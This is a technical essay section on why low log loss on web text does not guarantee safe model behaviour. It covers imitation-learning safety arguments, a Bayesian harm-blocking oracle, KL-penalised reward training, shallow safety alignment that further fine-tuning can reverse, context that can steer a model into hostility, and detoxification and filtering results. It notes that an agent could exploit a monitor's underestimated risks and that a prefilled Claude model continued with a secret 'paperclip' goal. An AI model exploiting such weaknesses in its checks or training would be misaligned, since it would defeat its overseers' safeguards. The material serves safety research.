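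Avoiding harm is only part of desired behaviour. A model that refuses every request counts as harmless, so developers also need to measure usefulness.

### Equal log loss, different harm

Adding two hostile models to the faithful and polite ones from the heated forum thread shows how little we can learn from the loss about which way a model departs from web text. All four models give "something else" the correct probability of 10 per cent.

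| Model | Ordinary replies | Insults | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| Polite | 89% | 1% | 0.784 |
| Hostile | 9.95% | 80.05% | 0.784 |
| Slightly less hostile | 15% | 75% | 0.557 |

The polite and hostile models have the same log loss, although the hostile one produces 80 times as many insults. The slightly less hostile model has a lower loss than the polite one but still insults people in three out of four replies.

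Two models can also make the same predictions in every context in the corpus and differ only on requests that never occur there. Their losses on the corpus are then identical, however large it is, even if one model refuses all of those requests and the other helps with all of them.

Ordinary training may seldom produce models with equal loss on the same corpus but different behaviour. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on what it calls the perplexity-capability correspondence. According to earlier research cited in the paper, models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. If the same holds for behaviour, two such models should act alike. But they would also be similarly faithful to the corpus, and so similarly likely to repeat its insults.

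The correspondence holds only for models trained on the same data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compares two ways of adapting a model to a new language, one of which keeps some English text in the training mix. Both versions had similar perplexity on validation text, but the version without English quickly lost much of its ability to handle multiple-choice prompts, which were unlike its training text. The difference is in ability rather than harm, but it shows that two real models can have similar perplexity on validation text and respond very differently to other inputs.

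Evidence from real pairs of models also suggests that the one with lower loss can behave worse. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that models trained with human feedback have higher perplexity than their base versions on text from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) finds that base models are more toxic than models trained on instructions or preferences. If both findings hold for the same models, the base versions have lower loss and produce more toxic output.

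*Scaling Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind paper, tested base models of several sizes, the largest of which was Gopher, on a tenth of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Larger models, which generally have lower loss, matched the tone of the prompt more closely, so they produced more toxic text after toxic prompts. This effect levelled off at about seven billion weights. Without a prompt, the models' text was slightly less toxic than their training data, and its toxicity did not increase with model size.

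### Restraint in the people a model imitates

Most people never commit a serious crime, so a good imitation of people should rarely attempt one. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make this argument about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a human, so an advanced imitator, which will probably be a good one, is unlikely to do this.

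Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention, and a goal-directed part of the network could make them. That part might then try to seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that its decisions would never have had a visible effect outside the computation. By Occam's razor, they argue, it would model its decisions as having no outside effect, so it would have no reason to interfere with the outside world.

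A weak point in the main argument is that no human has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so the historical record may reflect a lack of power as much as restraint. The argument also does not extend to common kinds of harm. Many people have written insults and fraudulent emails, so an AI that writes them may be imitating people very well.

Theory supports the idea that low log loss leads a model to behave like its demonstrator when there is only one. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses an imitator that learns as language models do, by minimizing log loss, in this case on an expert's actions. It proves that the imitator's policy comes close to the expert's and that the imitator performs nearly as well when it acts by itself. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the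 task. This partly answers the worry that a model's small errors will lead it into unfamiliar contexts, provided that the expert's policy is one the imitator can learn.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a result for far more general situations, in which a mistake may be irreversible. Their imitator can ask the demonstrator for help. It starts with a list of possible descriptions of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it ranks the descriptions from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the total weight of that description and those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining description gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator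 to choose instead.

Suppose that the demonstrator is a forum member who never insults anyone, and that three descriptions remain.

| | Ordinary reply | Insult | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Description B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Description C (true) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Imitator acting alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |

The imitator never insults anyone, and it asks for help 30 per cent of the time. If it had averaged the three descriptions with equal weights, it would have insulted people 10.7 per cent of the time. As long as the true description stays on the list, the minimum probability across the descriptions for an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Even counting the decisions it hands over, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any action, where θ is its probability of asking.

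According to the theorems, the true description stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − c/P, where P is its prior weight, and requests for help become rarer over time. If the description stays on the list, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. In a simulation of a travel agent with demanding clients, the imitator asked for help in about 487 of 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

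The theorems require the true description to be on the initial list, which must be finite or countable. The fraction c must be well below P, which nobody knows in advance. The result about unlikely events also requires the environment to respond the same way whoever acts, and the demonstrator to be available throughout. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the first condition is unrealistic in many settings.

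The numerical guarantee is also very weak. If all the descriptions in the travel simulation have equal prior weight, the formula gives an informative limit only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 20 quintillion zeros after the decimal point. The imitator did far better in the simulation than the theorem guarantees.

A language model makes no requests for help during pretraining, and log loss measures its distance from the demonstrator in the direction that gives less protection. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that training to imitate can be expected to make only the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator small. If an imitator insults people in 1 per cent of its replies and the forum member it imitates never does, this divergence is only 0.01 nats, but the divergence from imitator to demonstrator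 is infinite. They add that in a new situation a Bayesian imitator must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little information to rule them out. Later training on rewards could make those actions more likely.

### Who the demonstrator is on the web

The demonstrator for a base model is everyone who wrote something in the corpus, including people who post threats. Even if a theorem guaranteed that the model was as restrained as this demonstrator, 30 per cent of its replies to the heated thread could still contain insults.

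Even if most writers would refuse a harmful request, a model that imitates them faithfully can still produce many harmful responses. Suppose 999 in 1,000 writers would refuse to explain how to make a poison and one would explain it. Given a million such requests, the model would provide about 1,000 explanations, which would be as good an imitation of web writers as its refusals.

Restraint sometimes means writing nothing, which leaves no text for a model to imitate. If nine out of ten readers of the heated thread close the page without replying, the corpus contains replies only from the remaining tenth. Insults make up 30 per cent of those replies, and a model trained on them learns that rate, even though only 3 per cent of readers insulted anyone.

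A developer could reduce these problems by training on recordings of a few careful people answering requests. The model would then learn from people whose restraint is worth copying, but the recordings would be a different source from the web and would provide far less text.

### Selecting good conduct with context

A model that has learned from both polite and hostile writers can infer from the context which kind it is imitating. Suppose two thirds of the people in heated threads are polite and insult others in 1 per cent of their replies, while the remaining third are hostile and do so in 88 per cent. Together they produce the 30 per cent rate of insults in the example. If the context includes earlier replies by the same person, a faithful model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

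| Earlier replies by the same person | Probability that the next reply is an insult |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One without an insult | 6% |
| Three without an insult | 1.1% |
| One insult | 86% |

After three civil replies, a perfectly faithful model is almost as restrained as the polite one, with no excess loss. This is a strong argument for fidelity, because a model that ignored who was speaking would not respond to these examples.

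The method works on real base models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a fixed 1,011-token prompt, with general instructions and three example exchanges, that makes a base model act as an assistant without further training. One example was enough for respectable results with the largest Llama 2 model. Marks and colleagues describe an older prompt with fourteen helpful conversations. They stress that the model is still predicting text and that the prompt only makes helpful responses the most probable continuation. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports results that fit this account: one base model refused harmful requests far more often after a description of a polite assistant.

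Context is a limited safeguard. In the example, no number of civil replies can lower the rate of insults below 1 per cent, because even courteous people insult others that often. A single insult raises the rate to 86 per cent, so a user who can add text to the context can also make the model behave badly. A model that is more faithful to web text follows both kinds of evidence more reliably.

When a text describes the speaker as an AI, the model also draws on what people have written about AI, including stories in which machines turn against their makers. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the start of a reply that stopped just before mentioning a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of a dangerous AI in a well-known thought experiment. They consider it very unlikely that the model's post-training had encouraged such a goal.

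A developer might instead ask for text by people known to be careful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers having a model predict what safe humans would write, including humans who do not yet exist, such as future researchers. This might let the model go beyond the abilities of the people in its training data. It still could not produce anything that no conceivable human could, and its safety would depend on whether the context selected safe people.

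### Modelling harmful text in order to moderate it

The same calculation can be used for moderation. After one insult, the odds that the writer is one of the hostile third are 44 to 1. The calculation depends on how often hostile people and other people each insult others, so a model that had never learned how hostile people write could not do it.

Results for real models agree. In *Scaling Language Models*, larger models were better at identifying toxic comments from a few examples, but they also responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (2024), one model generates text while a second, trained on toxic text, is used to identify tokens to avoid. The output was usually less toxic when the second model was the larger of the two. The researchers infer that larger models capture the distribution of toxic text better.

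These results are a good reason to include an accurate model of harmful text somewhere in a system. This can be a separate model that checks responses, so the model that responds to users does not need to write harmful text. A low loss on toxic documents would be useful evidence about the checking model, which has to recognize abuse.

### Testing harm on deployment prompts

The statistical methods used to bound log loss can also bound how often a model responds harmfully. A developer needs to replace the web documents with prompts from the deployed model's users, and the log loss with a judge's verdict on each response. For a finished model, a simple test on new prompts is enough.

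Suppose a developer draws 3,000 independent prompts, samples one response to each and finds none harmful. If the true rate of harmful responses were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives r = 0.1 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of 2.2 per cent. One harmful response would raise the exact limit to about 0.16 per cent.

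A limit of 0.1 per cent still allows 1,000 harmful responses in a million requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million prompts with no harmful responses. If the developer tried 20 versions of the model on the same 3,000 prompts and released one that passed, the union bound would raise the limit to 0.2 per cent.

The result applies only to prompts from the same source as the sample. If one request in 1,000 asks for help with a poison, the sample of 3,000 contains about three of them. The model could help with every such request and still give harmful answers to only 0.1 per cent of all requests. Dividing by the harmful share weakens this result, as it does average log loss, and the remedy is to test 3,000 poison requests separately. Even then, people who want harmful answers may change their wording after the test.

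The limit also applies only to the harm the judge detects. In the audit by Mendu and colleagues, GPT-4 Omni detected 79 per cent of toxic web pages. If a judge detected the same share of harmful responses, a test in which it found none would put the upper limit on the true rate at 0.13 per cent. The test gives no limit for kinds of harm the judge never recognizes.

A test of 3,000 prompts can show that harmful responses are rare, but even a low rate may be too high if a single response could cause a catastrophe.

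### Bounding the harm of each action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose checking each action before an AI takes it. Their system assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the system uses the most pessimistic one that is still plausible and blocks the action if that theory's estimate of harm is too high.

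Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent and imply risks of harm of 0.1, 2 and 50 per cent, respectively. The weighted average risk is about 0.8 per cent. The system selects plausible theories by the same rule as the imitator that asks for help. If c is 0.05, it drops the least probable theory and uses a risk of 2 per cent. If c is 0.005, it keeps all three and uses 50 per cent.

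Under the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk does not exceed this pessimistic estimate at any time or for any action. The theorem holds even if the data are not independent. It requires a finite or countable set of theories that includes the true one, and c must be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight. Someone must also specify harm as an event that either happens or does not. A simpler version for independent data from an unchanging source needs no c, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

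Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and an unusually high reward causes a fatal explosion. The system blocked almost every action when c was very small, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With c close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. The limit on each action also has to be strict because an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each has a 93 per cent chance of dying, even if the system estimates every risk exactly.

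Unlike a bound on log loss, the guarantee concerns harm itself, but nobody can yet calculate it for a system that deals with the real world. Bengio and colleagues list finding a cautious theory, avoiding excessive caution and interpreting harm in ordinary language among the open problems. The data may also not distinguish a theory about actual harm from one about recorded harm, since the two make the same predictions until the recording fails. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

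## Post-training as departure from the pretraining distribution

Post-training trains a model towards a new target, which usually raises its log loss on web text. In the forum example, a developer can cut insults from 30 per cent of replies to about 1 in 50,000 while keeping the model fairly close to the base model by the measure that reward training uses, but the model's log loss on web text in that context almost quadruples. Real chat models also predict web text worse than their base models do, although the difference is much smaller and probably has little to do with insults. Safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of a reply, and further training can partly reverse its effects.

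### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss function as pretraining but applies it to demonstrations of good responses. For a fixed set of demonstrations, minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between their distribution and the model's, as Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. The best model therefore matches the demonstrations, just as the best base model matches web text. If 1 per cent of the demonstrators' replies to heated threads were insults and 89 per cent were ordinary replies, the best model would be the polite model, with its excess loss of 0.784 nats on web text.

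Generalization bounds also apply to post-training, where they certify closeness to the demonstrations. The base model predates the demonstrations, so the developer can treat it as given and use a prior that describes only the change in the weights. Suppose the demonstrations contain 50 million tokens and the change compresses to a million bits. With a loss range of 21.6 bits, the token-level theorem gives a margin of 1.8 bits per token. Such a bound would be more reassuring than one on web text because people chose the demonstrations for their quality. But the demonstrations are a far smaller and narrower collection than the web, and the bound would not cover requests unlike those in them.

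### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reward training, or reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, has a different optimum. If only the reward counted, the best model would always give the response with the highest reward, however odd, and any flaw in the reward would show up in every reply. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. That model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, but for simplicity this example assumes that it is the base model and that the base model matches web text exactly, so p stands for both.

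Let r(w) be the reward for response w. Training looks for the distribution q that maximizes

Σ q(w) r(w) − β KL(q‖p)

where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(w) log q(w)/p(w), and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define a new distribution

q*(w) = p(w) exp(r(w)/β) / Z

in which Z is the sum of p(w) exp(r(w)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log p(w) = log q*(w) − r(w)/β + log Z. If we substitute this for log p(w) in the penalty, the rewards cancel and the objective becomes

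β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

Here β log Z does not depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the objective is greatest when q = q*. The best model is therefore the base model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

If insults in the heated thread get a reward of −1, everything else gets a reward of 0, and β is 0.1, then the multiplier for an insult is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. After rescaling, the probability of an insult falls from 30 per cent to about 0.002 per cent. Ordinary replies rise to 85.7 per cent and "something else" to 14.3 per cent.

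Ordinary replies are still six times as common as "something else", because the formula preserves the base model's proportions among responses with the same reward. The post-trained model therefore still imitates the web among these responses, and it can keep producing insults that the judge fails to recognise. If a third of the insults are sarcastic and the judge gives these a reward of 0, open insults almost disappear, but sarcastic ones rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent of replies.

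The formula also shows why the base model's coverage matters. If a good response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and β is still 0.1, a base probability of 1 in 1,000 rises to 96 per cent, but a base probability of 1 in a million rises to only 2 per cent. Actual training may not reach even 2 per cent if the response is never sampled.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The penalty and the log loss measure the distance between the same two distributions in opposite directions. The table shows both for the heated thread as the penalty gets weaker.

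| β | Insults | Divergence from the base model, KL(q‖p), in nats | Rise in log loss on web text, KL(p‖q), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.29% | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.36 | 2.64 |
| 0.05 | about 1 in a billion | 0.36 | 5.64 |

KL(q‖p) is an average over the replies that the post-trained model writes. The model hardly ever writes an insult, so the enormous change in the probability of insults barely affects the average. Every other reply has become more likely by a factor of about 1/0.7. The logarithm of this factor is 0.357, and KL(q‖p) would be no higher than that even if the model never wrote insults.

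KL(p‖q) averages the change in loss over the replies that people write on the web, 30 per cent of which are insults. With β at 0.1, the loss on each insult rises from 1.2 to 10.8 nats. This adds 2.89 nats to the average, while better prediction of the other replies subtracts only 0.25. KL(p‖q) grows without limit as training pushes the probability of insults towards zero.

The penalty in reward training is therefore small for leaving text out and large for adding it, while the opposite is true of log loss. Adding a vile remark that never occurs on the web barely raised the faithful model's log loss, but it would make KL(q‖p) infinite. This is useful in post-training, which aims to remove some of what the web contains without introducing anything worse.

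However, the penalty for diverging from the base model protects against new faults less well than it appears to. Real base models give every string some probability, so the penalty for adding a vile remark is finite. A divergence of 0.36 nats is enough to raise a response's probability from one in a million to 3.8 per cent. If a faulty reward favoured that response, a model could learn to produce it that often while staying as close to the base model as the one that had only stopped insulting people.

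*SafeSteer* (2026) uses the same direction of KL divergence to train a student model on its own responses, guided by a teacher model. Suppose the teacher refuses harmful requests in two equally common ways, and the student always uses one of them. The divergence from student to teacher is log 2 (0.69 nats), but the divergence from teacher to student is infinite. The student-to-teacher direction therefore lets the student settle on one clear form of refusal, which is the reason *SafeSteer* gives for choosing it.

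The probability of an insult stays above zero in all of these cases. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so for any finite reward and any β above zero, q*(w) is zero only where p(w) is zero. At β = 0.1, a model that wrote a million replies to heated threads would produce about 20 insults. Training may stop short of the optimum, in which case the number could be much higher.

### Web text in the reward objective

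Some developers have deliberately limited the rise in log loss. In 2022, OpenAI found that reward training made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, worse at some standard language tests. It therefore added the pretraining loss to the objective, so the model kept training to predict ordinary text while it learned from rewards.

The heated thread shows how log loss on web text can conflict with the reward. If this loss is added to the objective with a weight of only 0.01, and β stays at 0.1, the best model insults people in about 0.5 per cent of replies, 270 times as often as without the extra term. Even a small weight keeps insults from becoming very rare, because log loss grows so quickly as the probability of a real continuation approaches zero.

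The conflict should be milder in practice because the pretraining loss applies to web pages and the reward applies to responses to users' prompts. A network that can distinguish the two can predict an insult on a forum page and still give a user a polite answer. The two parts of the objective favour different outputs in the same context only when a prompt closely resembles a web page.

### LLaMA 2 before and after chat training

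In their token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues calculated bounds for base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 on the Amber corpus. The figures here are for models with two bits per weight.

| Weights | Base model (bits per token) | Chat model (bits per token) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.28 | 4.54 | 0.26 |
| 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.77 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 6.14 | 6.40 | 0.26 |

A shorter table in the main text of the paper gives the bound for the largest base model as 6.39 bits, with error rates identical to those that the full table lists for the chat model. Both the preprint and the conference version contain this mismatch, probably because the chat results were copied into the wrong row. Comparing 6.39 with 6.40 would therefore wrongly suggest that chat training made almost no difference at this size.

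With three or four bits per weight, the gap is between 0.30 and 0.35 bits. The chat model did worse in all nine comparisons, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions of a model have the same number of weights and compress to files of similar size, so the gap comes mainly from the loss measured on Amber, not from the margin the theorem adds to it.

The bound is as valid for a chat model as for a base model, because the theorem covers every model at once, however it was trained. But the bound compares the model with Amber, so a chat model scores worse for answering politely where a web page would not. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for dialogue hurts next-token prediction, but this does not mean that fine-tuning made the model worse at anything its users want.

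The gap is also a poor measure of safety training. Chat training changed the format, length and tone of LLaMA 2's replies as well as its willingness to help with harmful requests, and the bounds cannot separate these effects. A rough calculation suggests that suppressing harmful text contributed little to the gap. A gap of 0.26 bits is 0.18 nats per token. With β at 0.1, the optimum for the heated thread raises log loss there by 2.64 nats. If one token in 10,000 came from such contexts, the average would rise by less than 0.0003 nats, about one seven-hundredth of the gap. Such contexts would have to make up nearly 7 per cent of the corpus to account for the whole gap.

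Most of the gap therefore probably comes from ordinary text. The error rates also suggest this. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the bound on how often the most likely token is wrong rises from 47.6 to 49.1 per cent, so the chat model appears to make somewhat less accurate top guesses as well as assign less probability to unusual tokens.

Isolating the effect of safety training would take a different experiment. A developer could train two copies of a base model on the same dialogues, omitting the safety examples for one copy, and compare their losses on harmful and ordinary documents separately.

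### Detoxification measured on toxic and neutral text

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, made separate measurements of this kind for a method that requires no further training. They looked for neurons that respond more strongly to toxic sentences, using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. For each neuron, they calculated how often it would respond more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random non-toxic one, which would happen half the time by chance. They then reduced the output of every neuron that scored above half, in proportion to the excess. A neuron that responded more strongly to the toxic comment in 75 per cent of pairs lost half its output, and one that did so in every pair would have lost all of it.

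They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and on toxic comments before and after the change. The table shows these results converted to log loss. It also shows the share of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for which a public classifier labeled at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

| Model | Rise in loss on Wikipedia (nats) | Rise in loss on toxic comments (nats) | Prompts with toxic output, before and after |
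|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | −0.03 | 0.28 | 38% → 29% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.06 | 0.60 | 38% → 18% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.03 | 0.66 | 40% → 24% |
| MPT 7B | 0.06 | 0.70 | 33% → 19% |
| MPT 30B | 0.04 | 0.58 | 39% → 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.58 | 38% → 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 4.22 | 38% → 22% |

In every model, toxic output fell, and the loss rose much more on toxic comments than on Wikipedia. A targeted departure from web text should ideally have this effect. GPT-2 XL's loss on Wikipedia fell slightly, so a model can become less toxic without getting worse at predicting neutral text.

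However, the size of the rise in loss does not reliably predict how much a model's behaviour changes. Llama 2's loss on toxic comments rose seven times as much as Mistral's, but its toxic output fell less than Mistral's. Comparing only the losses would have ranked Llama 2 as by far the most detoxified model. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a few extremely unlikely tokens can dominate an average loss, whereas sampled text depends mainly on which tokens are fairly likely.

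The comparison between the two kinds of text also has a weakness, because Wikipedia articles differ from toxic comments in style as well as toxicity. Before the change, most of the models had a perplexity of 150 to 200 on the comments and below 10 on the articles. Some of the later rise in perplexity may therefore reflect a general loss of skill with short, informal writing. Measuring the loss on non-toxic comments from the same source would settle this.

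Even with a targeted method, neutral text can account for most of the overall rise in loss. If 4 per cent of web text behaves like the toxic comments and the rest like Wikipedia, then on Mistral's figures the average loss rises by 0.13 nats, and about four fifths of that comes from the neutral part. When Suau and colleagues asked annotators to compare continuations, the annotators judged the modified model less toxic in 35 per cent of pairs and more toxic in 14 per cent, but also less coherent in 32 per cent and more coherent in 14 per cent.

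### Changes in the first few tokens

Post-training also departs from the base model unevenly within a single reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes safety training as shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. The paper compares safety-trained models with their base models and finds that most of the KL divergence lies in these early positions. It also finds that making simple refusal openings more likely can bring a base model to a similar level of safety.

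Some concentration of the divergence at the start of a reply is natural. Suppose that a base model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 1 per cent of the time, that this always leads to a refusal, and that every other opening leads to help. After safety training, the model begins with "Sorry" 99 per cent of the time. All 4.5 nats of divergence from the base model are in the first token. The later tokens need no change because the base model already completes the refusal after "Sorry".

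*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this to explain how training proceeds. The slope of the loss is steep near the start of a demonstrated refusal, because the base model would usually have begun differently. A few tokens later, the base model already gives the next word of the refusal a probability close to 1, so the slope is close to zero and training changes little. The paper proves a version of this under an assumption about how strongly earlier tokens determine later ones. It considers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

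The optimum under a KL penalty would not be shallow in this way. The formula for q* applies both to whole replies and to the remainder of a reply already begun. Suppose that, after starting to help with a harmful request, the base model would stop and refuse in only 1 per cent of cases. If the reward is −1 for a completed harmful reply and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.1, the optimal model stops and refuses in 99.6 per cent of them.

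Real training may miss this part of the optimum because it includes so few relevant examples. Demonstrated refusals begin with the first word, so none of them shows a reply that starts to help and then stops. In reward training, the model learns from its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom writes any other opening. How it would continue after a different opening therefore has almost no effect on its average reward. Average log loss has the same weakness on rare harmful text.

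Researchers have since tried to control where the change occurs. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before and during their answers. The trained models' KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general prompts. These results come from the method's own developers. KL divergence also measures only how much the probabilities changed, so a model could differ from its base version at every token without being any safer.

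*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead makes use of the concentration. Its model first writes an assessment of the conversation and then a decision token, which determines how it responds. The model's divergence from a version without the safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. Both versions differ from the base model from the first token onwards, because the base model starts answering immediately. Measuring divergence from the base model would therefore mix the effects of the new format and the safety training, just as the LLaMA 2 bounds mix the effects of dialogue and safety training.

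*SafeSteer* limits the change to the model by penalizing divergence from student to teacher only on a small set of safety-related tokens, since a penalty over the whole vocabulary also alters tokens that the model needs for other tasks. The paper reports that this removes the usual decline in general ability. The LLaMA 2 comparison suggests one way to check this strong claim, which is to measure log loss on ordinary web text before and after training.

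### The tendency to revert

Ji and colleagues argue that post-training is both shallow and unstable. They call a post-trained model's tendency to return towards its pretraining distribution "elasticity". It has two parts: pretrained models tend to keep their original distribution, and the further post-training has moved a model, the faster it moves back when later training pushes in the other direction.

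In their theoretical argument, a language model is a compression program with limited capacity that has to compress a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller post-training dataset and a still smaller third one. As the third dataset grows, the program compresses the other two less well. Under their theorem, if the pretraining dataset is k times the size of the post-training dataset, performance on the post-training dataset changes roughly k times as fast as performance on the pretraining dataset.

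Ji and colleagues compare this with two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the less stiff spring stretches further. The size of each dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to the stretch. If the pretraining dataset were 6,000 times larger than the post-training dataset, a disturbance that changed the model's divergence from the pretraining dataset by 0.0001 nats would change its divergence from the post-training dataset by roughly 0.6 nats. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so this gives only a rough idea of the scale.

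The theorem also makes assumptions that do not fit ordinary post-training. It assumes a vocabulary of only two tokens, a particular statistical shape for each dataset, and a model that learns all the datasets together. When a model learns them together, its best predictions are an average weighted by dataset size. Suppose heated threads provide 593 million tokens of web text, as in the earlier estimate for Olmo 3, and polite demonstrations in the same kind of thread provide one million. A model trained on the mixture would still insult people in 29.95 per cent of its replies. In practice, demonstrations have much more influence because they come last, when training no longer includes the web text that would counteract them.

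The experiments are better evidence. Ji and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned post-trained models further, performance fell quickly until the models were near the pretraining distribution, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data. These results fit their theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a change confined to a few tokens is easy to undo.

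Responses that post-training has suppressed can therefore resurface. The formula for the optimum suggests why a small change may be enough. With β at 0.1, reward training lowers the score of an insult by 10 relative to the other replies, and raising it by 10 restores the proportions of web text exactly. Training on rewards or demonstrations does not require the network to lose what it learned in pretraining about how people insult each other or how a poison works.

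## Filtering and rewriting the pretraining text

Developers can change what low loss means by changing the corpus before pretraining. They can remove or label harmful documents, or add and rewrite text so that good conduct becomes more common in the corpus. Removing text seems to work well for keeping a model from learning rare technical facts, but less well for preventing toxic language, which a model can put together from ordinary words. When text about well-behaved AI systems was added as about 1 per cent of the corpus, small models chose better answers in multiple-choice tests, but OpenAI found little lasting benefit for a larger model in more realistic tests.

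### How each method changes the target

In web text, the heated forum thread continues with an insult 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a developer has a classifier that detects nine in ten insults and never flags any other reply. The table shows what a perfectly faithful model would learn from the text after the developer uses the classifier to filter or rewrite it.

| Training text | Ordinary replies | Insults | Something else |
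|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Recognized insults removed | 82.2% | 4.1% | 13.7% |
| Labelled text, after the label "good" | 82.2% | 4.1% | 13.7% |
| Labelled text, after the label "bad" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two ordinary replies added for each existing reply | 86.7% | 10% | 3.3% |

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues studied the labelling method, which puts a label before each piece of pretraining text to show whether a classifier rated it acceptable. When the finished model writes for users, a program inserts the label for acceptable text. The method removes no text from the corpus, so the model still learns how hostile people write, and the protection depends on who controls the label. Across both labels combined, the model produces insults 30 per cent of the time.

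The model trained without the recognized insults has an excess loss of zero on its own corpus but 0.376 nats on the original web text, so a developer who judged it by its loss on unfiltered pages would call it worse. The same proof gives generalization bounds for the filtered corpus, and these would guarantee that the model is close to text in which insults are rare. A perfect classifier would leave 85.7 per cent ordinary replies and 14.3 per cent something else. Reward training approaches the same proportions when its penalty is weak.

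In practice, filters usually remove whole documents, so a filter that drops every heated thread removes the context along with the insults. Log loss then does not constrain how the model continues such a thread, and its behaviour depends on what it has learned from novels, news reports and calmer forums.

### Toxicity filtering on C4

Welbl and colleagues retrained their 1.4-billion-weight model on three filtered versions of C4, which excluded documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. They then tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts and measured log loss separately on the least toxic documents (scores below 0.1) and the most toxic (0.5 or more). The toxicity columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

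| Filter threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Loss, least toxic documents | Loss, most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter achieved much of the effect with little damage to the model. It raised the loss on the most toxic documents by 0.54 nats and on the least toxic by only 0.03. The strictest filter removed more than three quarters of the corpus and did more damage. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent, and the overall loss rose to about that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters.

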